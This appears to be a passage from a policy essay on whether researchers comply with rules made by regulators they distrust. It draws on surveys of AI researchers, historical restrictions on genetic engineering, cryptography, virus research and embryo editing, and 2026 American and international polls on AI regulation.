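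These researchers accepted a good deal of responsibility and, as a group, did not seem opposed to regulation. Two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should answer for the systems' effects. Almost all thought it important for regulators to consider how AI affects different groups, and more than 65 per cent wanted some limit on the material companies can use to train their models. A majority thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities.

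Rules against catastrophic research are a harder case. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents for the one thing that worried them most, only about 3 per cent named an existential risk, such as human extinction. Misuse, misinformation and lost jobs were more common answers. Someone can take extinction seriously without worrying about it most, and opinions may have changed considerably since 2024. But if many researchers still think this way, they would suspect even an honest, competent and polite regulator of solving the wrong problem. Four per cent worried most about regulation itself. Some feared too little of it and others feared bad rules, including one who wrote of "poorly thought out policy making resulting from hype and misconceptions".

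The UCL paper reports no question about trust in regulators, so its findings can't be compared with the 2019 scores. The team's earlier report, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), found that AI researchers and ordinary citizens differ on who should make sure people use AI safely. It also found that researchers tend to want the public involved once a technology exists, not while they are still deciding what to develop. This is a problem for rules on research, which by definition apply at that earlier stage.

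Neither the 2019 nor the UCL survey measured whether AI researchers comply with safety rules. Respondents who favour review in principle could still resent a board that delayed their paper, and those who oppose it could still comply without much thought. A good test would measure researchers' trust in the regulator first, then compare what they tell the regulator with an independent record of what they did, such as logs of computer use. The Martinson surveys had no such record, even though they covered scientists whose work has been regulated for decades.

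### Complaining, leaving and evading

Distrustful researchers can leave, or stay and complain, instead of evading rules. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), called these two responses to an organisation in decline exit and voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives complaint more time to work. Hirschman was writing about firms, parties and states, but the distinction helps explain the behaviour of Keith-Spiegel and Koocher's investigators. A professor can't choose another university's review board without changing jobs, and the one who lost two appeals had used up the official means of complaint, so the remaining options were to give in or evade the rules.

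An invented example compares evading a rule, appealing against it and moving abroad. Suppose a researcher feels no duty to obey and values a forbidden experiment at 10. With a 5 per cent chance of detection and a penalty of 50, evasion is worth 10 − 2.5 = 7.5. An appeal has a burden of 1 and a 30 per cent chance of success, so it is worth 3 − 1 = 2. Moving to a country that allows the experiment has a burden of 6, so it is worth 10 − 6 = 4. The researcher therefore evades the rule. If extra inspections raise the chance of detection to 15 per cent, evasion is worth only 2.5, and the researcher moves abroad. The inspections prevent the violation, but the experiment still goes ahead.

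In this example the researcher wants to do more than the rules allow. AI companies also employ people with the opposite complaint, who distrust their employer because they think it is too reckless. In the 2019 survey, 31 per cent of researchers said they would resign or threaten to resign if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25 per cent said they would speak out in the media or online. Those answers were about a hypothetical case, but the year before, some 3,000 Google employees had signed a petition against Project Maven, the company's work on image analysis for the US Department of Defense, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The protest worked, perhaps partly because the company knew how easily its engineers could find other jobs.

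In 2026 several people resigned publicly. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026), public attention to the risks of AI surged. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent, though he judged current models to be low-risk. Since Hubinger and Coxon both took the danger seriously, fear of AI alone can't explain why Coxon left.

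David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, made the general case for leaving in his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026).

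These departures are evidence that distrust can lead researchers to resign rather than evade rules. They are weak evidence about how researchers would treat a distrusted regulator, because Coxon and Robinson were objecting to companies. Resignations are also much easier to see than evasion, since staff who quietly work around a safety rule don't tell the press. A list of public departures will therefore make distrustful researchers look more principled than they are on average.

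Hirschman warned that when exit is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and the organisation loses its best critics. An AI company might lose the employees most likely to object to a dangerous training run or to tell an inspector about it. Those who leave can speak more freely, and Coxon's resignation got public attention that an internal memo would not have. But the field moves so fast that former employees' knowledge goes out of date within months. If everyone who shares Bengio's concerns followed his advice, a regulator arriving the following year would have to learn about the company's experiments from employees who had been content to stay.

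## How earlier restrictions on dangerous research fared

Earlier restrictions on dangerous research in other fields provide evidence of what researchers did, as well as what they said in surveys. This section covers four cases: genetic engineering, cryptography, research on dangerous viruses, and the editing of human embryos. They differ in who made the rule, how much researchers trusted that body, and how it could punish people who disobeyed.

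### Genetic engineering and the Cambridge hearings

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some feared that an altered bacterium could escape and spread disease. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and a few prominent colleagues published a letter calling for a moratorium until an international conference had assessed the hazards. The letter had no legal force and many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed".

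That statement can only apply to laboratories that other scientists could see. Around the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons programme that came to use the same techniques, and nobody abroad would have noticed a breach there.

Trust probably helped in the open laboratories, because the request came from leaders of the field who were giving up experiments of their own. Scientists who complied also gave up little, since the pause lasted only about seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists and a few lawyers met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976, and scientists who ignored them could lose their NIH grants. Compliance was good but imperfect. In 1977 a team in San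 Francisco that was racing to clone the insulin gene used a DNA carrier the NIH had not yet certified, and later destroyed the results.

The guidelines did not satisfy everyone in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments. Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, reports that trust in institutions was very low after Vietnam, Watergate and the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, loathed Harvard and warned that a "Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory. When councillors asked whether there was zero risk, scientists answered with probabilities, which was poorly received. Some residents even saw the scientists' earlier restraint as a sign of danger, because they thought nobody would accept limits on harmless work.

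The council held two hearings in the summer of 1976. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, it then voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the experiments that the NIH considered more dangerous. It also appointed a review board of residents, including a physician, a nun who worked as a nurse, and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company. None of the members had done biological research. Harvard's scientists waited while the moratorium ran for another three months and the board did its work.

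The board operated like a jury and listened to both sides. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that it heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, then deliberated for 25 hours. It unanimously decided that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. According to the National Library of Medicine, one addition gave laboratory technicians seats on the committees that oversaw the work. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban failed in February 1977. The council, including Vellucci, then voted unanimously to adopt the board's rules.

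Eight other cities and two states later passed their own laws. When companies wanted to open laboratories in Cambridge in the 1980s, the city gave them stricter rules than the universities had, and they came anyway. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits there. Sam Lipson, the city's director of environmental health, thinks clear oversight helped attract them.

Of the four cases, this is the best example of distrust turning into acceptance. Residents who distrusted Harvard could rely instead on neighbours who had spent months on the question. But the board approved the research, so the case doesn't show whether scientists would have obeyed a refusal. Tom Maniatis, then a young assistant professor at Harvard, didn't wait for the board's decision. Gizmodo reports that he moved his laboratory to Cold Spring Harbor in New York because of the controversy.

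Historians disagree about what to learn from the period. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, see the first NIH guidelines as evidence that scientists can regulate themselves. An essay that the Center for Genetics and Society republished fifty years after Asilomar is more critical, and suggests that self-government by scientists may win the public's acquiescence rather than its trust. Events in Cambridge support this criticism, since residents there accepted the scientists' rules only after examining and amending them. The rules have lasted well, though, and the NIH did not propose a replacement for its guidelines until August 2026.

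### Cryptography and the National Security Agency

Biologists could believe that Berg had no hidden motive for asking them to stop. Researchers in cryptography, the study of codes, had more reason to be suspicious of the US National Security Agency (NSA), because it breaks foreign codes and better public codes make that harder. In the mid-1970s, academics began publishing powerful new methods, including public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first sharing a key.

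Critics already suspected the NSA of interfering with the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher the government had approved for civilian use. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard*, the agency had not tampered with the design, but it had convinced IBM, which designed the cipher, that a shorter key would be enough. This finding probably reassured few people, because shorter keys are easier to find by trying every possibility.

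*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes a 1977 letter warning an engineering society that papers at its next symposium might violate the law on arms exports. The writer gave only a home address but turned out to work for the NSA, whose director later denied that the agency was behind the letter. The society held the symposium anyway, and the government did nothing. Professors presented some of their students' papers so that university lawyers would defend the presenters.

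Soon afterwards the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee, to keep an encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It didn't tell him why, for how long or how to appeal. Three inventors in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, the Patent Office attributed their order to the Army, but the Army's reviewer had advised against secrecy and the NSA was responsible. This was nearly the opposite of the procedure Tyler recommends. The inventors complained to the press, protests followed, and the government lifted both orders within months.

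In 1980 the American Council on Education brought together mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's lawyer to find a compromise. They rejected compulsory review before publication because, without security clearances, they didn't feel able to judge the need for secrecy, and because they thought researchers would be more likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme. Under their plan, authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain any objection as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser, but nobody had to follow the advice.

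By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It objected to two, and in both cases everyone was satisfied with the solution. Forty-six was a substantial number for a field that published fewer than 100 papers a year, although nobody counted the papers that authors kept to themselves. Davida, who sat on the group, had voted against the plan because he thought voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. The NSA had the opposite worry, that a "blockbuster" paper would reach the public before anyone could stop it.

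The NSA scheme shows that researchers will share information with an agency whose motives they doubt if doing so demands little of them. Authors faced roughly a four per cent chance of an objection, and they could ignore it. The scheme did not reveal whether a researcher would have withheld a career-making discovery at the agency's request.

The scheme also left the larger dispute unsettled. A 1981 study for the NTIA, the telecommunications office of the US Commerce Department, predicted more conflict between civilian and military needs if policy stayed the same, and that conflict came in the 1990s. American law treated strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it without a licence was a crime. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread worldwide over the internet. The government investigated him but brought no charges.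 Supporters of free encryption printed program code in books and on T-shirts, taking advantage of looser rules for printed matter.

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip as a compromise. The chip would provide strong encryption for telephones, but the government would hold keys that let the police listen in with legal authorisation. Researchers, companies and civil liberties groups opposed it, and the administration eventually abandoned it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government, and in 1996 a federal court in California ruled that source code was speech protected by the constitution. In 2000 the government dropped most of its restrictions on exporting retail and open-source encryption.

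Distrust clearly contributed to this defeat, because opponents said openly that they feared surveillance. They also objected because software companies were losing foreign customers and online shops needed strong encryption. Enforcement was weak too, since people could easily take code short enough to print on a T-shirt across any border. For these reasons, the government might still have lost even if researchers had trusted it completely.

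### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

In 2011 scientists announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between mammals. This was gain-of-function research, which gives a virus or other organism new abilities, often to learn how a pandemic might start. After an outcry, flu researchers paused their experiments in January 2012. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that new US government rules followed a month after the pause ended.

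As with recombinant DNA, the researchers themselves had asked for the pause, and no one is known to have broken it. In 2014 the government imposed another pause by withholding federal money from experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It resumed funding in 2017 under a framework for reviewing risky proposals individually. Reason (2025) points out that fear of a pandemic from a laboratory accident was mainstream before arguments about COVID-19 polarised the subject.

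Rules that work through funding apply only to people who want the funding. When researchers at Boston University created a hybrid COVID-19 virus in 2022, the university said the rules didn't cover the study because the government hadn't funded it, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*. If the university was right, it broke no rule, even though the virus's risks didn't depend on who funded the study.

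The most damaging dispute concerned bat coronavirus experiments that the NIH had funded at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China through an American organisation, EcoHealth Alliance. In 2016 the NIH decided that the funding pause did not cover the work. In 2021 it said EcoHealth had failed to report promptly that one altered virus made mice sicker than expected. EcoHealth disputed this, and the government later barred it from federal funding for five years. The viruses in the experiments were only distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19. But COVID-19 first appeared in the same city, so people who suspected a laboratory leak now had a reason to distrust both the scientists and the agency that had approved their work.

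The pandemic increased the pressure for stricter rules. In May 2024, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for them, gave a new policy an A minus but regretted that the public would get little detail about the riskiest projects, Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times*. Universities had a year to prepare for the policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*), but the replacement took more than 14 months.

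In the meantime the NIH suspended 40 projects. About half involved tuberculosis, which scientists don't usually consider a pandemic threat because it spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Others dealt with antibodies and did not use dangerous organisms directly. These details come from Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, says in the report that the administration treats scientists, rather than disease, as the enemy.

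The government was suspicious of researchers too. In *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the White House accused them of using subjective readings of earlier policies to escape oversight. Yet the new policy, which the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July, still depends on researchers' judgement. It bans federal funding for work on any biological agent that has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes, such as easier transmission, and that "could result in significant negative societal consequences". Before applying for funding, scientists must decide whether their proposal meets this definition and state their answer in writing. If they answer "possibly", a new independent panel reviews the project.

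The panel may audit up to a quarter of the negative answers each year, so p in the earlier formula is at most 0.25 in a given year, even if auditors never miss anything. That is just under Paternoster's 30 per cent threshold. The penalty F is severe, because offenders can lose their current grants and up to five years of federal funding in the life sciences, which could end a career. It can also fall on scientists who fail to recognise that an experiment has unexpectedly become dangerous. Gronvall objects that researchers run experiments precisely because they can't predict the results. A cautious scientist may therefore avoid a whole subject, including useful work the government never meant to stop.

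Even people who want strict rules have doubts about these. Lipsitch told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. The policy gives agencies two different deadlines for issuing detailed guidance, 120 days and 180 days. In November 2026, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still listed the NIH's guidance as pending and the suspended research as paused.

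Those suspensions are fairly strong evidence against the claim that rules always fail without trust. Many of the scientists distrust the administration, but the government pays for their work and could stop paying. But the evidence covers only projects the NIH had identified, and it is too early to know how many scientists will describe an experiment misleadingly, find private money or move abroad. Laboratories without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and a binding rule for them would probably need a new law.

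### He Jiankui and edited embryos

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese ministerial guidelines from 2003 prohibited this use of embryos but set no specific penalty. He had recruited couples in which the man had HIV, though the rules barred HIV carriers from this kind of fertility treatment. According to investigators in Guangdong province, he got around this by having other people take the volunteers' blood tests, and he also forged an ethics approval.

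Little suggests that He Jiankui distrusted Chinese regulators or thought they had treated him unfairly. He wanted to be first. He had prepared videos for the public and was about to speak at an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong. He and his colleagues had also written ethical principles for the field, which a journal published that week and later retracted. The investigators said he was pursuing fame and profit. That explanation suited the authorities, since it blamed one man rather than weak supervision, but it fits his behaviour better than distrust does.

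Fairer treatment by an ethics board probably would not have changed his behavior, but a higher chance of detection might have. Several people could have raised that chance, including some American scientists who had heard about the plan or the pregnancy beforehand. A few advised him against it, but none raised a public alarm. Their private disapproval did not lead to a report, as with the scientists who said they would overlook a collaborator's misconduct.

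China punished He Jiankui and then changed the law. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan, and convicted two collaborators. An amendment to the criminal law, in force since March 2021, makes it a crime to implant an edited human embryo, with up to seven years in prison for the most serious cases. Later guidelines repeated the ban on clinical use. No further cases have been confirmed in China, perhaps because other scientists were never tempted, feared prison, or kept their work secret.

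### The cases side by side

The table separates rules within each field where the rule-maker or the penalty changed.

| Restriction | Who made it | Trust in the rule-maker | Penalty | Known compliance | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Leading biologists | Fairly high among scientists | None | Very high in open laboratories | NIH guidelines in 1976 |
| Cambridge DNA rules, 1976–77 | City council, advised by residents | Low at first, higher after the hearings | City enforcement | Harvard waited; one laboratory moved away | Permits for universities and companies |
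| Review of cryptography papers, from 1981 | Academic study group and the NSA | Low towards the NSA | None | About 46 papers submitted by 1982 | Wider conflict in the 1990s |
| Encryption export controls, 1990s | US government | Low | Criminal prosecution | Poor; programs spread abroad | Most controls dropped in 2000 |
| Bird flu pause, 2012–13 | Flu researchers | High among researchers | None | No known breach | New US rules in 2013 |
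| Virus funding pause, 2014–17 | US government | Mixed | Loss of federal money | Disputed, as in the Wuhan case | Review of individual proposals |
| Virus research ban, 2025–26 | US government | Low among many scientists | Up to five years without federal money | 40 projects paused; hidden work unknown | Detailed guidance still pending |
| Embryo editing in China, to 2018 | Chinese ministries | Apparently not the main issue | None specified | One known evasion | Prison and a new criminal law |

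Compliance was not better where penalties were severe. The 1974 moratorium and the 2012 pause carried no penalty and had no publicly known breaches, whereas people spread encryption software around the world at the risk of prison. But both pauses were short, and researchers could expect to resume their work afterwards. Researchers had also asked for the pauses themselves. Both cases combined trust with little sacrifice, so they can't show which of the two produced the compliance.

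The cases are also not a fair sample. They are famous because something went wrong in public or because scientists were proud of what they had done. Successful evasion leaves few records, and the cases that do come to light may have unusual causes. He Jiankui, for example, was caught because he wanted to publicize his work. Suppose that 20 scientists evade a rule out of ambition and another 20 because they distrust the regulator. If half of the ambitious scientists eventually reveal what they did, but only one of the distrustful ones does, the record will contain ten cases of ambition and one of distrust. A historian would conclude that ambition causes about 90 per cent of evasion, when the true figure is half.

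It is also hard to say what would have happened without each rule. The feared epidemic from recombinant DNA never came, but most of the experiments now seem to have been safe, so there might have been no epidemic even if everyone had ignored the rules.

### What carries over to AI

The NIH could enforce its guidelines because university biologists depended on its grants. The leading AI companies pay for their own research, so threatening to withdraw government funding would have little effect on them. The 2026 virus policy has the same weakness with private laboratories, which it can only encourage to comply. To restrict AI companies, a government would have to use its control over chips, electricity or building permits instead.

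Large training runs are a better target for such controls than encryption was, because they need data centres, whereas encryption code could be carried across a border printed on a T-shirt. Published training methods and models would be as hard to recall as PGP, and a company or researcher might argue, as Bernstein did, that publishing code is protected speech. Controls on AI research would therefore have to work before publication, when only the company's own staff may know what it has developed.

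The cryptography scheme also had two advantages that an AI regulator might lack. The NSA understood the papers as well as their authors did, and the field consisted of a few dozen people who mostly knew one another. Frontier AI research involves far more people, many of them working for competitors, so informal pressure from colleagues would be weaker. But a regulator could hire experts and, as in the cryptography scheme, allow appeals to a panel it didn't control.

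An AI review board of ordinary citizens, like the one in Cambridge, could help deal with public distrust by hearing evidence from both sides for several months and recommending conditions for a project. Such a board would struggle with secrecy, because AI companies guard their methods, while the scientists who gave evidence in Cambridge were free to describe their experiments. The residents of Cambridge also had a natural claim to decide, since they would have been the first victims of a leak from Harvard. An AI board's claim would be weaker because a dangerous model could harm people anywhere.

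The biggest difference may be how the restrictions change over time. Biologists grew more confident as experiments with recombinant DNA went on without accidents, and officials could relax the guidelines, so compliance became easier each year. AI models become more capable every year, so rules might have to become stricter just as the work becomes more valuable. None of these cases includes researchers who obeyed a burdensome rule for many years even though they distrusted its makers and did not depend on them for money. A lasting limit on AI training might require several rival companies to do this at once.

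## What the public wants and whom it trusts to do it

A democracy can keep rules on AI research only if voters support them and accept their downsides. Large majorities of Americans want AI regulated, but few trust the politicians who would make the rules or the companies that would have to follow them.

### American polls in autumn 2026

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. Sixty-four per cent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, and 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Asked which party would handle AI better, 23 per cent named the Democrats and 21 per cent the Republicans, while 39 per cent trusted neither to do a good job. Thirty-one per cent approved of President Trump's handling of AI.

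AI companies did no better. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 74 per cent of adults had little or no trust in the companies' leaders, including 45 per cent who had none. It also found that 86 per cent thought companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". On a question closer to research itself, 30 per cent said American AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 per cent said they should slow down.

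Two October polls also found strong demand for rules. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66 per cent wanted more regulation, up six points from December 2025, and only 12 per cent wanted less. Even among people who said they loved AI, 57 per cent wanted more. The University of Southern California surveyed 2,980 Americans for *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026), and 76 per cent said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. On data centres, 71 per cent did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest, and 59 per cent did not trust the national government at all.

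None of these questions measures trust in an AI regulator directly. AP-NORC asked about parties, Quinnipiac about company leaders and USC about data centres. Navigator asked about regulators, but had people pick the three they trusted most from a list, so someone who left out a federal agency did not necessarily distrust it. *AI Governance*, a report by the AI policy nonprofit Fathom, is based on an earlier survey of 2,036 people, from 29 January to 4 February, which found much higher figures.

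| Who should regulate AI or set guardrails | Trusted, Fathom, early 2026 | Among the three most trusted, Navigator Research, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | 71% | 48% |
| Technology or AI companies | 61% | 21% |
| Federal agencies (Navigator: a new AI agency) | 51% | 33% |
| Elected officials | 37% | – |
| An international organisation | – | 21% |
| None of those listed | – | 17% |

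The 61 per cent for technology companies is hard to reconcile with Quinnipiac's finding that only 24 per cent had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies. People may think better of companies in general than of the executives they see in the news. Trust may also have fallen between February and September, a period of widespread warnings about rogue AI agents. But independent experts came first in both surveys, and that ranking is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

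### Trust in other countries

Trust in government to regulate AI varies widely between countries. In early 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025, *How People Around the World View AI*). In the median country, 55 per cent did and 32 per cent did not. Trust ranged from 89 per cent in India to 22 per cent in Greece. Americans were almost evenly divided, with 44 per cent expressing trust and 47 per cent distrust.

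Some of this trust depends on who is in power. In March 2025, two months into a Republican presidency, 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36 per cent of Democrats. In many of the other countries, trust also varied with party or support for the governing coalition. If people saw a new AI regulator as the president's own, it might lose the trust of one half of the country and gain that of the other at each change of government.

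People also depend on foreign regulators, because most leading AI companies are American or Chinese. In the median country, 53 per cent trusted the European Union to regulate AI, 37 per cent trusted the United States and 27 per cent trusted China. More people distrusted than trusted the United States, and the same was true of China.

British opinion looks much like American opinion. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and data, found that 89 per cent of people in the UK wanted an independent AI regulator with powers, and that 84 per cent feared the government would favour technology firms. People with that fear have a good reason to want a regulator that doesn't answer to ministers.

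### How trust relates to support for rules

This combination of demand and distrust has two simple explanations. People may want rules because they distrust companies, in which case low trust in government need not reduce that demand. Or distrust of government may limit which rules people will accept, even if they like the general idea of regulation. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how the same people answer questions about both regulation and trust.

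*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023. The survey measured support for slowing AI down through public campaigns and government regulation, and for three bans: on developing AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentient AI.

Their main measure of trust in government averaged three answers: how much people trusted governments as a part of AI systems, whether they thought governments have the power to regulate AI development, and whether they thought governments have the power to enforce the rules effectively. The last two are about capacity, since someone can believe a government is powerful and still fear what it will do. For companies, the researchers combined general trust with beliefs about whether AI developers put safety before profit and can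 control what they build.

People who trusted government more were more supportive of both a slowdown and bans, and people who trusted companies more were less supportive of both. These comparisons hold constant the other kinds of trust and characteristics such as age and politics. One standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers are spread) more trust in government went with 0.23 standard deviations more support for a slowdown and 0.20 more for bans. The same difference in trust in companies went with 0.27 less support for a slowdown and 0.11 less for bans.

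When Bullock and colleagues added perceived risk from AI to the analysis, it had by far the strongest link with support for a slowdown (0.49) and for bans (0.59). The figures for trust in government fell to 0.16 and 0.12, and trust in companies no longer predicted views on bans. Perhaps people who trust the companies are less willing to ban advanced AI mainly because they think it is less dangerous.

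The researchers also repeated the analysis using only the direct question about trust in governments. The link between trust and support for a slowdown dropped from 0.23 to 0.09. Much of the apparent effect of trust therefore seems to come from the belief that the government is able to regulate. This fits Knowles and Richards's argument that people want to see rules enforced. It also suggests that a government could gain support by proving its competence, even if people don't yet think better of its motives.

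This simpler analysis also allows comparisons between different kinds of people. The figure for a slowdown was −0.21 for trust in companies and −0.38 for trust in AI technology itself. For someone one standard deviation above average in trust in government and one below average in the other two, the model predicts support for a slowdown 0.68 above average (0.09 + 0.21 + 0.38). For someone one below average in all three, it predicts support 0.50 above average (−0.09 + 0.21 + 0.38). So a person who distrusts all three wants a slowdown almost as much as a person who trusts only the government. With the three-part measure the gap is wider, 0.87 against 0.41, but the more distrustful person still wants more restriction than average.

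Without these adjustments, people who trusted government more were less supportive of a slowdown, with a correlation of −0.28. This is because trust tends to be general. People who trusted the government usually trusted companies and AI as well, and saw less need for a slowdown.

All of this comes from a single survey, so it can't show what causes what. For example, people who want a ban may persuade themselves that the government could enforce one.

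A later, much larger study did not find this pattern. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. They asked how far people agreed that AI requires regulation, and found that neither trust in government nor trust in technology firms made a significant difference. For firms, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction, with the most trusting people a little more in favour of regulation. Perceived risk again made a difference, with people who saw AI as a high risk scoring 0.63 points higher on the seven-point scale than those who saw it as a low one.

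The two studies may disagree because they asked about different things. People can agree that AI "requires regulation" without supporting any particular rule. Someone who trusts AI companies could easily want light rules that help those companies sell their products, but might well oppose a ban on their most ambitious work. Bullock's questions are more relevant to rules on dangerous research, though they are older and only about the United States.

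The link between trust in institutions and views of AI may also differ between groups. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analyzed whether 40,960 people in 24 countries thought AI was good or bad for humanity. They sorted respondents into eleven groups by values and social position, without using their opinions of AI. In some groups, such as one of religious traditionalists and one of secular individualists, people who thought their country's institutions were competent and honest also viewed AI more favorably. In others, there was no clear link.

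Flanders and Nungsari suggest two reasons why trust in institutions could matter. Some people may welcome AI because they trust the authorities to steer it responsibly, and others because they distrust the authorities and hope that machines will replace corrupt or biased officials. Those who distrust officials would presumably resist giving them power over AI research. This is speculation, because the survey did not cover either motive. The effect of trust also differed between groups, but those differences did not persist when the researchers defined the groups in other ways. The only robust finding was that people who are optimistic about science in general tend to think AI is good for humanity, and that this link is stronger in some groups than in others. Even that finding is weak evidence of people's views on regulation, as Navigator's AI enthusiasts show.

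### People who want rules from a government they distrust

In the USC figures, 76 per cent of Americans think the government does too little to regulate AI, and 59 per cent do not trust it at all on data centres. Those shares add up to 135 per cent, so at least 35 per cent of Americans must hold both views. These people want more regulation even though they do not trust the government at all on a closely related subject.

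Party differences support the same conclusion. Democrats were less likely than Republicans to trust the United States to regulate AI in 2025, yet in the USC survey 86 per cent of Democrats and 68 per cent of Republicans said the government was doing too little. If distrust of the government in office were the main obstacle, fewer Democrats than Republicans should have said this. But Democrats tend to favour regulating business in general, so they may want rules from a future government they would trust more.

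People who distrust the government may distrust AI companies even more. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between alternative policies. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), found that they preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 per cent to 24, and compulsory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22. Only 16 per cent would stop individual states from regulating AI, perhaps because people who distrust the federal government want their state to be able to regulate it too.

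Lundgren and Tallberg tested the same preference with an experiment. They showed each person pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI and asked which was better. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers combined these features at random so they could measure how much each one changed people's choices.

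The aim of a proposal mattered most. Proposals for safety won 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation, while government won only about 3 points more often than firms. People preferred government in China, Germany, the UK and the US, had no clear preference in India and South Africa, and slightly preferred firms in Brazil. Even the less popular options were rated above the middle of the scale on average. So people seem to care much more about what the rules are for than about who writes them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that distrust of the rule-maker determines what they will accept.

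But the experiment didn't let people choose independent experts, the most popular answer. It also didn't cover research. Its hypothetical proposals dealt with AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, where people can picture the harm more easily than with a training run.

The public's preference for experts over politicians resembles that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2019, who trusted scientific bodies most. This preference might be an example of what O'Neill calls intelligently placed trust, if people have noticed that companies have money at stake and politicians have elections to win. But people might also be trusting a general idea of "independent experts". When the experts are unnamed, people can't consider who pays them or how they have handled unpopular decisions. An actual AI board would have to earn its reputation through its work, as the DNA review board in Cambridge did.

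Experts also have no legal power of their own. Fathom, which wants third parties to have a larger role in overseeing AI, concedes that the institutions Americans trust most have the least power. Somebody would have to appoint and pay the experts, and only a government can force companies to let them in. A panel of experts could still reduce how much the public has to rely on politicians, provided a new president couldn't dismiss it.

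### What people would give up

People give up nothing by supporting a rule in a poll. Asking whether they still want it after hearing its downsides is a better test, and several surveys in 2026 asked this.

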